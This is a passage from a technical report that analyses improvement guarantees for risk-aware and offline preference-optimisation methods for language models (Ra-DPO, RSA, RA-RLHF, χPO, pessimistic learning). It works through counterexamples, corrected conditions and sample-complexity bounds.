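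The appendix proof goes wrong in its first line, which writes the new policy's value as an average over its responses. An expected reward is such an average, but a nested risk-adjusted value is not. With V as just defined, the advantages V_old(s plus z) − V_old(s) along a response still telescope to its reward minus V_old(x). Averaging over the new policy's responses therefore proves

E_new[r] ≥ V_old(x)

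which compares the new policy's expected reward with the old policy's risk-adjusted value. This is easy to satisfy and can hide a loss on both measures. Suppose the old policy picks evenly between +2 and −1, so that its mean is 0.5 and its worst half averages −1. A new policy that picks evenly between +2 and a previously unused token with reward −2 has a mean of 0, and its worst half averages −2. It is worse on both counts, but its average advantage is 0 − (−1) = +1, so it satisfies the condition.

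One of the printed equations can also be read as applying the measure to the token after z and an ordinary average to z itself. Under this reading, the gamble on +2 and −1 is still a counterexample to the lemma if the gamble comes at the second token and the first token is fixed.

### A condition that does guarantee improvement

The repair is to judge the new token choice by the risk measure instead of by its average. The condition becomes

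ρ_{z from π_new}[ V_old(s plus z) ] ≥ V_old(s) at every prefix s

If the risk measure is translation-invariant, this condition is the same as requiring the risk-adjusted advantage to be nonnegative, whereas the original lemma uses the average advantage. This report's proof works backwards from the end of the response.

1. On a finished response, both policies have the same value, namely its reward.
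2. Suppose the new policy's value is at least the old policy's at every prefix one token longer than s.
3. By monotonicity, V_new(s) = ρ_{z from π_new}[V_new(s plus z)] is then at least ρ_{z from π_new}[V_old(s plus z)].
4. By the condition, that is at least V_old(s).

Repeating the step back to the prompt shows that the new policy's risk-adjusted value is at least as high from every prefix. The proof requires monotonicity and a limit on response length, but not concavity or translation invariance. If ρ is the mean, the condition is the original per-prefix condition. The condition is stricter for a risk-averse measure, and the even gamble on +2 and −1 fails it when compared with a sure 0.

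The exact maximiser of Ra-DPO's token-level objective passes. With the risk-adjusted values just defined, it is

π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) exp( V_ref(s plus z)/β )

The exponential factor increases with the value of the next prefix, so the chance of reaching a value above any given level is at least as high as under the reference. Such a shift cannot lower CVaR or the entropic measure, so the corrected condition holds at every prefix for every β. Zhang and colleagues' broader claim, that maximising their objective improves the policy, is therefore right for the exact maximiser once the measure acts on the random token, but it needs a different proof.

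The corrected result does not guarantee a higher expected reward. A policy that moves from the even gamble on +2 and −1 to a sure −0.2 satisfies the condition for both risk measures, although its expected reward falls from 0.5 to −0.2. This change counts as an improvement under a risk-averse objective, but a developer who also wants a higher average reward needs the ordinary condition too.

The result also doesn't cover the static measure, which is the one that matters to someone who cares about the worst responses users will see. In the first section, always starting with A and then following the reference lowered the average of the worst half from 0.5 to 0. That policy still meets the corrected condition with equality, because the prompt and the prefix A both have a nested value of 0 under the reference.

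### The sequential risk ratio

Ra-DPO's loss replaces the sequential KL divergence of TDPO with what Zhang and colleagues call the sequential risk ratio:

D_ρ(y) = Σ_t ρ_{z from π_ref}[ log( π_ref(z | s_t) / π(z | s_t) ) ]

If ρ is the mean, this is the sum of forward KL divergences in TDPO1. Ra-DPO1 scores a response by β log(π/π_ref) + βD_ρ(y) and trains on the difference between the two scores. Ra-DPO2 adds the weight α and the stop-gradient from TDPO2. It therefore has the same problem as TDPO2, that an exact match to the preferences is not a stationary point of training.

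Two steps in the derivation hold only for some measures. One takes the factor β outside ρ, which is correct for CVaR but not for the entropic measure, where rescaling the outcomes changes the degree of risk aversion. The other moves a minus sign inside ρ, replacing −ρ[log(π/π_ref)] with ρ[log(π_ref/π)]. These are equal when ρ is the mean, but for CVaR the change swaps the two tails, so the average of the worst outcomes becomes an average of the best.

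The sign error changes which policy the loss trains towards. By the argument used for TDPO1, adapted here to a risk measure, the exact minimiser with the correct sign is the risk-adjusted one-step policy above. With the printed sign and a CVaR that averages low outcomes, as the paper's concavity assumption requires, the exact minimiser is instead a risk-seeking one-step policy that values each prefix by its best outcomes.

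The appendix, however, defines CVaR for costs, where the worst outcomes are the highest. If the loss uses that formula, the two reversals cancel and the minimiser is risk-averse again. The convention also changes the meaning of the levels Zhang and colleagues test, which range from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.99, CVaR under the reward convention averages everything except the best 1% and is nearly the mean, whereas under the appendix's convention it averages only the most extreme 1%.

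The table shows the result each version would produce in the two-token case at β = 1, with unlimited comparisons and Bradley–Terry judges. All figures were calculated for this report, and the risk measures average over half the outcomes.

| One-step policy that values prefixes by | Starts with A | Expected reward | Worst half, whole response | Worst half, nested | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
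| (Reference) | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Worst half | 27% | 1.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Mean, as in TDPO1 | 73% | 3.14 | 2.28 | 2.32 | 0.55 |
| Best half | 95% | 3.79 | 3.58 | 3.59 | 1.08 |

All three policies improve on the reference by every measure shown, but the cautious one improves least, even on the measures of risk. It avoids A because the reference often follows A with the worthless D, although the new policy follows A with C 98% of the time. Distance from the reference explains only part of the gap. Raising β to about 1.8 brings the policy based on means to the same divergence as the cautious one, and the worst half of its outcomes still averages about 1.3, compared with 0.99 for the cautious policy. Even in the risk-neutral case, the one-step policy judges the first token by the reference's continuations instead of its own, and pessimism about those continuations makes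 the problem worse here. Caution at the first token would make more sense if the later tokens were hard to improve.

For the last three policies in the table, the nested value is slightly higher than the static one, although Zhang and colleagues describe nested measures as more conservative. After A, these policies pick D less than 2% of the time. The nested measure mixes these failures with good outcomes before it compares A with B, while the static measure counts each failure at full weight.

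Their stated aim is to limit the damage to a model's reasoning when training moves it away from the reference, which is narrower than the word "risk" implies. Lemma 3.3 concerns reward, not distance from the reference, so even a correct version would not prove that the loss controls drift. They also warn that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity. For harmful content, they suggest adding risk measures to methods that model reward and harm separately.

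### A separate limit on harm

The same group did so in December 2025. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each response a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. Its method, Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), tries to raise the reward while keeping the cost below a threshold d. RSA uses the Ra-DPO recursion for both quantities, and the paper's Proposition IV.1 is Lemma 3.3 with almost the same proof, so the objections above apply unchanged.

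RSA's Theorem IV.2 makes a stronger claim, though the paper includes no proof. It covers an idealised algorithm that, in each round, maximises the average reward advantage minus the KL penalty, subject to a limit on an estimate of the new policy's cost. According to the theorem, the reward objective never falls from one round to the next and the cost always stays within the threshold.

The safety half depends on an upper bound on the new cost:

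new cost ≤ current cost + average cost advantage + β KL(π_new ‖ π_ref)

Zhang and colleagues attribute the bound to the trust-region theorem of Schulman and colleagues. But in that theorem, the divergence is multiplied by a constant that grows with the largest advantage and the length of the process, and a developer cannot replace this constant with a freely chosen β. The bound can fail with such a β, as the earlier example shows, where the surrogate was +0.8 and the true change was −0.8. If we reverse the signs to turn the rewards into costs, the estimated change in cost on the reference's prefixes is −0.8, and the penalty at β = 0.1 adds about 0.25. The bound then implies that the cost falls by at least 0.55, but it rises by 0.8. The inequality holds in this example only if β is at least 0.65.

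The reward half can fail even with single-token responses, where these difficulties disappear. Suppose the model either refuses, with reward 0 and cost 0, or answers in full, with reward 1 and cost 1. The reference answers 10% of the time, β is 0.1 and the cost threshold is 0.5. After the first round, the model answers about 46% of the time, just within the limit. In the second round, the algorithm adds the new policy's cost advantage over the reference to the current cost of 0.46, so it counts most of the increase twice. It therefore allows the model to answer at most about 14% of the time. The expected reward falls from 0.46 to 0.14, and the penalised objective also falls.

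This calculation keeps the reference fixed, as the algorithm's inputs suggest. If each round instead used the current policy as the reference, that policy would always satisfy the limit and the drop would not occur. The bound on cost would still need the right constant.

In practice RSA works in two stages, first training for helpfulness and then for safety. Theorem IV.6 says how the second policy follows from the first, but its proof loses a minus sign. With a multiplier λ that sets the price of harm, the correct solution at each prefix is

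π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) exp( (Q_reward − λ Q_cost) / ((1 + λ)β) )

The printed version multiplies the first-stage policy by an exponential that increases with cost. For example, two tokens might have equal rewards and equal probability under the reference, but costs of 0 and 1. At λ = 1 and β = 1, the correct policy picks the costly token 38% of the time, while the printed version picks it 62% of the time.

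The trained model need not have this fault, because Zhang and colleagues derive the loss by assuming that judges prefer the response with the higher c, which treats c as a safety score rather than a cost. Training on comparisons in which the safer response wins should then move the model toward safer responses, as intended. A practical variant of RSA averages the weights of the helpfulness-trained and safety-trained networks, but the improvement theorem does not extend to the averaged network.

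### Measuring risk over the whole response

Other methods apply the risk measure once, to complete responses, which avoids the problems with the recursion and optimises something closer to what users experience. When the reward is pass or fail, the choice of measure hardly matters for a single prompt, because a higher success rate never lowers any of these measures. The choice matters more when rewards vary in size or when training must trade performance on one prompt against performance on another.

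A risk measure also matters only when a KL penalty or some other constraint limits the policy. Without such a limit, the best policy would always produce the highest-reward response, so there would be no uncertainty in the reward for a risk measure to act on.

RA-RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the KL penalty inside the measure. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method maximises, on average over prompts, the CVaR of the regularised reward

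G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

and does so by ranking sampled responses and updating the policy on the low-reward tail. At the reference, the logarithm is zero and the objective is simply the CVaR of the reward. One might expect, as with J, that any increase from there must raise the tail reward too. It need not, because the penalty becomes a bonus for responses that the new policy produces less often than the reference.

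In a constructed example, the reference policy assigns probability 30% to a bad response with reward 0, 69% to an adequate one with reward 1, and 1% to an excellent one with reward 10. The new policy assigns them 35%, 15% and 50%. At β = 0.5, the average of the worst half of G rises from 0.40 to 0.47, but the average of the worst half of the actual rewards falls from 0.40 to 0.30 because the bad response is more likely. This report derives a limit on such losses. If the objective on a prompt has not fallen below its starting value, the CVaR of the reward can be at most β log(1/q) lower than under the reference, which is 0.35 at β = 0.5 and q = 50%.

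This problem does not arise when the KL penalty is outside the risk measure. At π = π_ref the KL term is zero, so the objective CVaR_q(r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the CVaR of the reward. Any policy that improves on the reference under this objective therefore raises the CVaR of the reward by at least β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Liu and colleagues keep the penalty inside and train one model for a range of risk levels. The model takes the desired level as an input, so a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining. They prove three results. The first gives the gradient of the objective when a second network learns the threshold η. The second shows convergence to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T updates. A stationary point may be far from the best policy. The third assumes that the model is within ε of the best possible objective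 at each risk level on a grid. Its shortfall at the levels in between is then at most ε + 2Lh, where h is the grid spacing and L measures how fast performance can change with the level.

None of these results compares the trained model with the reference. The third would show an improvement over the reference if ε + 2Lh were smaller than the reference's shortfall from the best policy, but ε is not known from training. Even then, the improvement would be in the CVaR of G, which does not guarantee an improvement in the CVaR of the reward.

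Some methods seek risk on purpose. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) maximises (1/κ) log E[exp(κr)] with the sign chosen to favour rare high rewards. Its Theorem 1 shows that the ordinary policy-gradient formula still works if one replaces the advantage of a response with

(1/κ) ( exp(κ r(y)) / E_π[exp(κ r)] − 1 )

This makes the method easy to add to existing software, but the formula only gives the gradient and doesn't prove that a finite update improves anything. For pass-or-fail rewards, the method multiplies the old advantage by a factor that depends on the prompt. At κ = 2, the factor is 1.78 when the model succeeds one time in eight and 0.48 when it succeeds seven times in eight. Training therefore shifts weight from easy prompts to hard ones, and a limited model could improve on the hard ones while losing some average accuracy.

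### A proof that each update improves

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an improvement theorem for whole-response risk. It is mainly about training a model to do well after best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The paper's algorithm covers both the result of this procedure and risk measures, neither of which is a simple average over the model's responses.

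Let F(π) be the quantity to improve. In each round, the algorithm computes how much F would change if the current policy made a response y slightly more likely. It uses that number as the reward for y in one ordinary update, with separate KL penalties for moving away from the reference and from the current policy. The analysis assumes that F is concave in the policy, so a mixture of two policies scores at least as high as the average of their scores. It also assumes that F is smooth, meaning that F falls below its linear approximation by at most L times the KL divergence between the new and current policies.

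With exact updates, the gap between the penalised objective and its best value after T rounds is at most

β KL(π\* ‖ π₀) / ( (1 + β/L)^T − 1 )

where π\* is the best policy and π₀ the starting one. If L is 1, β is 0.1 and the divergence is 1, the gap is below 0.001 after 50 rounds. The proof also shows that the objective F(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) never falls from one round to the next. If training starts at the reference, F therefore always exceeds its initial value by at least β times the current divergence. This is a real guarantee of improvement over the reference, and the step that establishes it uses smoothness but not concavity.

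Takakura and colleagues point out that the risk-seeking entropic measure is concave in the policy, while the two risk-averse measures are convex. For example, if one policy always earns 0 and another always earns 4, their average CVaR at the 50% level is 2, but an even mixture of the two has a CVaR of 0. Because CVaR is convex, the theorem on reaching the best policy does not apply to it.

The guarantee for each round still holds, by an argument worked out here. For a fixed threshold η, the CVaR formula at the start of this section is an ordinary average over responses. The true CVaR is the largest value over all thresholds, so keeping the old threshold never overestimates the new policy's CVaR. If an update raises this estimate minus the KL penalty, it raises the true objective by at least as much. With exact updates, the policy's CVaR never falls below the reference's.

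It can still stop improving well short of what is possible. In the two-token case with β = 1, the threshold for the worst half under the reference is 1. All rewards of 1 or more then count the same, so the update makes AD rarer but does not favour AC, which has a reward of 4, over the responses that start with B, which have a reward of 1. The average of the worst half rises from 0.50 to 0.91 and the penalised objective from 0.50 to 0.76. The threshold is still 1 after this update, so later rounds change nothing. Training therefore never reaches a policy that produces AC more than 99% of the time, which would have an objective of 2.62.

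Takakura and colleagues also prove a version for inexact updates. It adds an error of up to 2(ε + δ)/β, where ε comes from estimating the rewards of responses from a sample and δ from imperfect optimisation. For best-of-N objectives with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound ε by [N(N − 1)]² divided by the number of sampled responses. Their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness use N = 4 and eight samples, so the bound on ε is 18. Since rewards can differ by at most 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings, even with perfect optimisation.

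## What a fixed set of comparisons can guarantee

A theorem may guarantee nothing when the sample is too small, as the bound for best-of-N training shows. Preference data may also omit some responses entirely. The exact minimisers of DPO and TDPO1 improve on the reference, but only if the comparisons include every pair of responses that the reference can produce. With fewer pairs, the loss can have many exact minimisers, some of them far worse than the reference.

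### A perfect fit that lowers the reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each one token long, and β is 1. Judges compare only the first two, perhaps because someone had already filtered out the third as offensive. The probabilities and rewards below are this report's own calculations.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Sequence-level optimum | Another perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
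| First | 1 | 45% | 73.1% | 7.3% |
| Second | 0 | 45% | 26.9% | 2.7% |
| Third | −10 | 10% | under 0.001% | 90.0% |
| Expected reward | | −0.55 | 0.73 | −8.93 |

Bradley–Terry judges prefer the first response to the second 73.1% of the time. The DPO loss depends only on the policy's odds of giving the first response rather than the second, and it is lowest when those odds are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Both policies on the right of the table have these odds, as does every policy that gives the third response some probability t and splits the rest in the same ratio. Once t exceeds about 12%, the policy's expected reward is lower than the reference's. DPO's implied rewards for the bad policy put the third response 5 points above the second, when its true reward is 10 points below, and no comparison in the data contradicts the implied ranking.

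TDPO1 fails in the same way, because its divergence terms cancel between one-token responses and leave the DPO loss.

TDPO2 happens to do better because its stop-gradient creates a pull towards the reference, which holds the third response at exactly 10% when the policy is fully flexible. At α = 0.5, training settles at probabilities of about 63%, 27% and 10%, with an expected reward of −0.37. But the pull acts only at prefixes in the data, so it would not protect a prefix that the comparisons never reach.

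### Global and partial coverage

Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the data-collection process produces the response y to the prompt x. Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that

π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y

For each response y, some policy always writes y, so this condition is equivalent to μ(y | x) ≥ 1/C_glo for every response. In the example, μ is zero for the third response, so no finite C_glo satisfies the condition. For text, C_glo is at best finite in principle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^2349 responses of 500 tokens, and C_glo must be at least that large.

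Partial coverage asks for the same bound on fewer policies. Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference:

π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C_loc whenever KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ k

Single-policy coverage limits it for one comparison policy π\*, usually the best one: π\*(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C\*.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs the global version. The proof uses three possible responses and assumes that the reference, which is the source of the data, never produces the third. Suppose a policy's implied rewards for the first two are each too low by a small amount h. The policy then gives those two a total probability of e^(−h/β), and the third can receive the rest, which is 9.5% at h = 0.1 and β = 1. This policy fits the reference's own responses almost perfectly, but the KL penalty for giving any probability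 to a response that the reference never produces is infinite, so the penalised objective J is minus infinity. The proof shows that an accurate fit permits such a policy, but it does not show that training will find one.

Global coverage is also sufficient. If τ² is the average squared error of the implied reward on the reference's responses, DPO's shortfall from the best J is at most a constant times C_glo τ. For text, C_glo is so large that this bound has no practical use. The theorem also assumes an accurate fit, which can fail when the policy class cannot represent every policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a case in which DPO can still move the policy in the wrong direction with unlimited comparisons and global coverage, depending on how often each pair occurs.

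Online training weakens the requirement even without new judgements. Here the model generates responses during training, and a reward model learned from the fixed comparisons scores them. Suppose its scores always lie between −R′ and R′. As with J, the trained policy's average score must exceed the reference's by at least the penalty. The scores can differ by at most 2R′, hence

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

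The data therefore only need to cover policies within that distance, and the shortfall is at most a constant times C_loc τ. Song and colleagues warn that C_loc can still be exponentially large, because the ratio on a rare response can be very large even when the KL divergence is small.

Bounding the scores makes a large difference in the three-response case. If the reward model scores the first two responses 1 and 0 and never scores any response above 1, the third has a probability of at most 14%. At 14%, the expected reward is −0.77, which is below the reference's −0.55 but far above −8.93.

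Song and colleagues turn this into a method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty measured on the model's own responses. In summarisation with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO had an average divergence from the reference of 27.1, compared with 44.9 for DPO, and a win rate of 46%, compared with 42%. In the example, a very weak penalty of this kind selects the policy closest to the reference among those that fit the comparisons perfectly. That policy gives the third response 11%, and its expected reward is −0.45, a small gain. If the third response had a reward of −30 instead of −10, the same policy would score −2.66, below the reference's −2.55. Staying close to the reference limits the damage from a response missing from the comparisons, but the penalty does not depend on whether that response is good or bad.

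### Assuming the worst about what is missing

The comparisons would be the same if the third response had a reward of +10. No method can distinguish the two cases, so a cautious developer wants a policy that is acceptable in both.

| Treatment of the third response | Its probability | Change in reward if it earns −10 | Change in reward if it earns +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad perfect fit | 90% | −8.38 | +7.62 |
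| Assume that it is very bad | about 0% | +1.28 | −0.72 |
| Keep its reference probability | 10% | +0.21 | +0.21 |

The main remedy in the theory is pessimism: lower each estimated reward by an allowance for uncertainty, then optimise the lowered rewards. The theoretical version of RTO does this for tokens. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a simple form for whole responses with numerical scores between 0 and 1, apart from noise. For S prompts and A responses, the algorithm averages the N scores observed for each response and subtracts

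√( 4 log(2SA/δ) / N )

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. It then reweights the reference by the exponential of the lowered score divided by β. A response with few scores gets a large deduction, so a lucky early score cannot make it dominate.

This kind of pessimism can still do worse than the reference, as the second row of the table shows. It avoids the third response, which the reference produces but the judges never saw, and that is a mistake if the response is good. If the comparisons are plentiful and come from the reference itself, the allowance is small on the responses the reference usually gives, so the possible loss is small too.

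A different form of pessimism leads to the third row. Let r range over all the rewards that fit the comparisons acceptably well, and choose the policy that maximises

min over r of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] }

Choosing the reference makes this quantity zero, so the maximum is never negative. If the true reward is among the candidates, the chosen policy's expected reward therefore cannot be lower than the reference's. This argument doesn't require coverage, which determines only how large a gain the method can safely achieve. If the data are uninformative, the best choice may be the reference. In the table, this rule keeps the third response at 10%, and a KL penalty with β = 1 splits the other 90% between the first two.

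A pessimistic method gives up the most when good responses are missing from the comparisons, because it lowers their probability or leaves it unchanged. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss also has no direct gradient to raise the probability of a high-reward response that appears in no comparison.

Pessimism is also hard to compute. Counting works for a short list of responses, but a neural network has no count for a response outside its training data, and searching over every reward that fits the data means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Song and colleagues give this as the reason an earlier pessimistic algorithm does not scale to language models.

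### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain pessimism from a small change to the DPO loss. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference, and they measure coverage by an average ratio:

C^π = E_π[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

This is 1 for the reference and larger for any other policy. C^π − 1 is the chi-squared divergence that appeared in the analysis of imitating successful responses. It matters here because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If err(y) is the error of a learned reward on the response y, then

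E_π|err| = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) |err| ] ≤ √( C^π × E_ref[err²] )

Comparisons of the reference policy's responses can make E_ref[err²] small, and C^π limits how much larger the error can be under another policy. Penalising C^π therefore accounts for uncertainty without estimating it explicitly.

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) replaces the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) in the DPO loss with

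φ(z) = z + log z

and clips the difference between the two responses' scores. For large z the new term z dominates. Let R be the range of the rewards. DPO's exact minimiser can make a response up to e^(R/β) times as likely as under the reference, while χPO's limit grows only as 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1 these numbers are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one common response and two rare ones. The reference model gives the common response, which has a reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each rare response with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One rare response has a reward of 1, and all other responses, including the second rare one, have a reward of 0. The learner knows that exactly one of the rare responses is good, but not which one. With probability about 13%, neither appears in the data, and the learner may then guess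 wrongly.

In that event, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the wrong rare response 96% of the time. By this report's calculation, its expected reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference model. χPO fits the same wrong reward but gives that response 0.5% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.50. Raising β to 0.1 would increase DPO's expected reward to 0.43. However, Huang and colleagues extend the construction to show that no β lets DPO match χPO's guarantee in general, and that adding an imitation term to DPO does not solve the problem either.

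Their main theorem compares the trained policy π̂ with any comparison policy π\*. With a suitable β, and up to a constant,

E_{π\*}[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ V e^(2R) √( C^{π\*} log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent and V bounds the differences between implied rewards. V can be as small as 2R. Reducing the shortfall by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The dependence on the reward range is much steeper, since the number of comparisons grows with e^(4R), which is about 9 million times larger at R = 5 than at R = 1. Huang and colleagues regard this exponential factor, which RTO's bound also contains, as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

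The best β depends on C^{π\*}, which a developer does not know. Choosing β without it still gives a guarantee, but the bound then contains C^{π\*} instead of its square root. The theorem also assumes that the judges' choices follow some reward. Huang and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary preferences, coverage of a single policy cannot be enough.

### When a small shortfall means a gain

If the comparison policy is the reference itself, C = 1 and the theorem implies that χPO is "never much worse than" the reference. This limits the loss but does not prove a gain. χPO provably improves on the reference if some comparison policy beats the reference by more than the theorem's bound for that policy. For theorems about J, such as RTO's, a gain requires the shortfall from the optimum to be smaller than β KL(π_ref ‖ π_β).

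The inequality behind χPO also gives a direct test of improvement for DPO, worked out here. Let τ be the standard deviation, over the reference's responses to a prompt, of the difference between the implied reward β log(π/π_ref) and the true reward. Then for any policy

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≥ β [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π) ] − τ √(C^π − 1)

The first term is the gain in implied reward. The second is the most that the average error can change when responses come from π instead of the reference. For TDPO1, the score S₁ replaces the implied reward, and the average of D_π over responses from π replaces KL(π_ref ‖ π). The inequality holds during training as well as at the minimiser.

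For the bad policy in the three-response case, the terms are 3.63 and 12.01, and the bound of −8.38 is almost exactly the true change. The fit error τ is 4.5 and comes entirely from the third response, so a developer who checked the model on held-out comparisons of the other two would measure an error of zero.

Training in practice moves a model much too far for this test to succeed. C^π is at least e^KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the divergence of 44.9 that Song and colleagues measured for DPO implies a coefficient of at least 3 × 10^19, whose square root multiplies τ by more than 5 billion. For HyPO the multiplier is at least 755,000. These multipliers describe the worst case, in which the reward model's errors favour the responses that the policy has made more likely. Optimisation tends to produce this pattern, though rarely to that extent.

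Coverage gets worse as responses get longer. If the average ratio for the next token is 1.01 at every prefix, C^π for a 500-token response is 1.01^500, or about 145. If the average ratio is 1.05, C^π is about 39 billion.

Token-level analysis still requires the data to cover complete responses. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies multi-step decisions and defines coverage by how often the optimal policy and the data visit each state and action. In many such problems, different routes lead to the same state, so data from one route can inform another. In text, only one route leads to each prefix. The probability of visiting the last prefix and token is therefore the probability of the whole response, so covering every step includes covering the whole response.

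### Faster rates and the limits on any method

For a fixed β the shortfall in J can shrink faster than the square root in Huang and colleagues' bound suggests. J is curved around its optimum, so small errors in the reward have only a second-order effect. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, start from the inequality

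J(π_β) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E[ (r − r̂)² ]

where r̂ is the learned reward. An error of 0.1 on every response costs at most 0.01 at β = 1. Squared errors fall roughly as 1/n, and so does the shortfall.

The average in this inequality is over a policy between the optimum and the learned policy, so the data would normally have to cover all such policies. Pessimism, which means that r̂ never exceeds r, removes that requirement. The responses with the largest errors are then those that r̂ underestimates the most, and they become less likely as the policy moves from the optimum towards the learned one. The average error is therefore largest at the optimum, so the data only need to cover the optimum.

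For a finite list of S prompts and A responses, Ji and colleagues find the rate up to logarithmic factors. The shortfall of their pessimistic algorithm is about SAC\*/(βn) when β is at least roughly √(SAC\*/n), and about √(SAC\*/n) when β is smaller. They construct problems on which no algorithm can do better. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar limit for more general reward models: in the worst case, any method needs at least about

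min{ 1/(βε), 1/ε² } × C\* × log N

samples for a shortfall of ε, where N measures the number of distinguishable reward functions. At β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and C\* = 100 that is about 100,000 × log N. This limit concerns the distance from the best policy. It does not contradict the pessimistic rule that never falls below the reference, because that rule may gain very little.

A stronger penalty reduces the shortfall but does not make a gain easier to guarantee. By our calculation, for large β the optimum leads the reference by about Var_ref(r)/(2β), which shrinks at the same rate as the bound on the shortfall. The number of samples needed to show an improvement therefore levels off as β grows.

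Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that a method can do without pessimism if rewards and reward models lie between 0 and 1. Every candidate for the optimal policy then stays within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference, so data that cover the reference cover all the candidates to some extent. Their theorem asks for

n ≥ 6 e^(2/β + 1) C log(N/δ) / (βε)

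comparisons, where C is 1 if both responses come from the reference. Song and colleagues' negative result does not apply because it allows implied rewards of any size.

The exponential factor greatly increases the number of comparisons the theorem requires at the values of β that developers use. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the learner only has to decide which is better. The theorem requires about 3,700 comparisons at β = 1 and about 680 billion at β = 0.1 to guarantee an improvement with 95% confidence. But a direct calculation shows that 58 comparisons are enough at any β, because a majority of the judgements will identify the better response.

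*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) explains such cases with a different measure, which scores only the response that the learned reward ranks highest. The paper assumes that under every candidate reward, the best response leads all the others by a fixed margin. The learner is then either exactly right or wrong by at least a fixed amount, and the chance of being wrong falls exponentially with n, so reaching an error of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε). The assumption suits a short list of distinct answers better than open-ended text, where many wordings are almost equally good. The result also does not apply to a model that samples its responses from the trained policy.

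The choice of penalty also affects the coverage requirement. Zhao and colleagues prove that with a chi-squared penalty in place of the KL penalty, the shortfall in the penalised objective does not depend on C\*, because the optimum and the learned policy both stay close to the reference. They assume that the data come from the reference, so this does not help with a response that someone has removed. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) considers a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π). The curvature of that penalty can depend on how small the reference's probabilities are, and the usual proofs then require coverage of every policy. TDPO1 uses the same divergence in a score rather than as a penalty, so such results do not carry over to it.

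### Token-level rewards and new comparisons

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, gives bounds for token-level rewards, using comparisons that the algorithm collects as it runs. In each round, a judge compares a response from the previous round's policy with one that an exploring policy generates to make the comparison as informative as possible. The algorithm then applies the pessimistic rule from the table. It considers every reward that fits the comparisons so far and chooses the new policy whose smallest gain over the previous policy, under any of those rewards, is largest.

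The bounds concern regret, the sum over K rounds of each policy's shortfall from the best expected reward. If a token's reward is a weighted sum of d features and responses have H tokens, then up to logarithmic factors

regret ≤ κ d H^(3/2) √K

and no algorithm can guarantee less than about d H √K. For some round to come within ε of the best policy, about κ² d² H³/ε² comparisons are enough. When one weighted sum scores the whole response, the factor H³ disappears. It arises because Jia gives every position its own d weights, while each judgement still covers only a pair of whole responses. Doubling the length multiplies the required comparisons by eight.

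The constant κ depends on the largest difference in reward between two responses. It is about 5 for a difference of 1, 150 for a difference of 5, and 22,000 for a difference of 10. Jia limits the size of each token's reward but not the total, so κ can grow exponentially with response length.

The table gives the leading terms for the methods in this section, without logarithms and constants. The first four rows measure the shortfall in J, and the last two measure the shortfall in expected reward.

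| Method | What the data must cover | Comparisons for a shortfall of ε |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Every response | C_glo²/ε² |
| Online training with bounded learned rewards | All policies within a KL distance of the reference | C_loc²/ε² |
| Reward fitting without pessimism, rewards from 0 to 1 | The reference | e^(2/β)/(βε) |
| Pessimism by counting, using scores instead of comparisons | The sequence-level optimum | SAC\*/(βε), or SAC\*/ε² for small β |
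| χPO | One comparison policy | R² e^(4R) C^{π\*}/ε² |
| Jia's token-level method | Nothing in advance | κ² d² H³/ε² |

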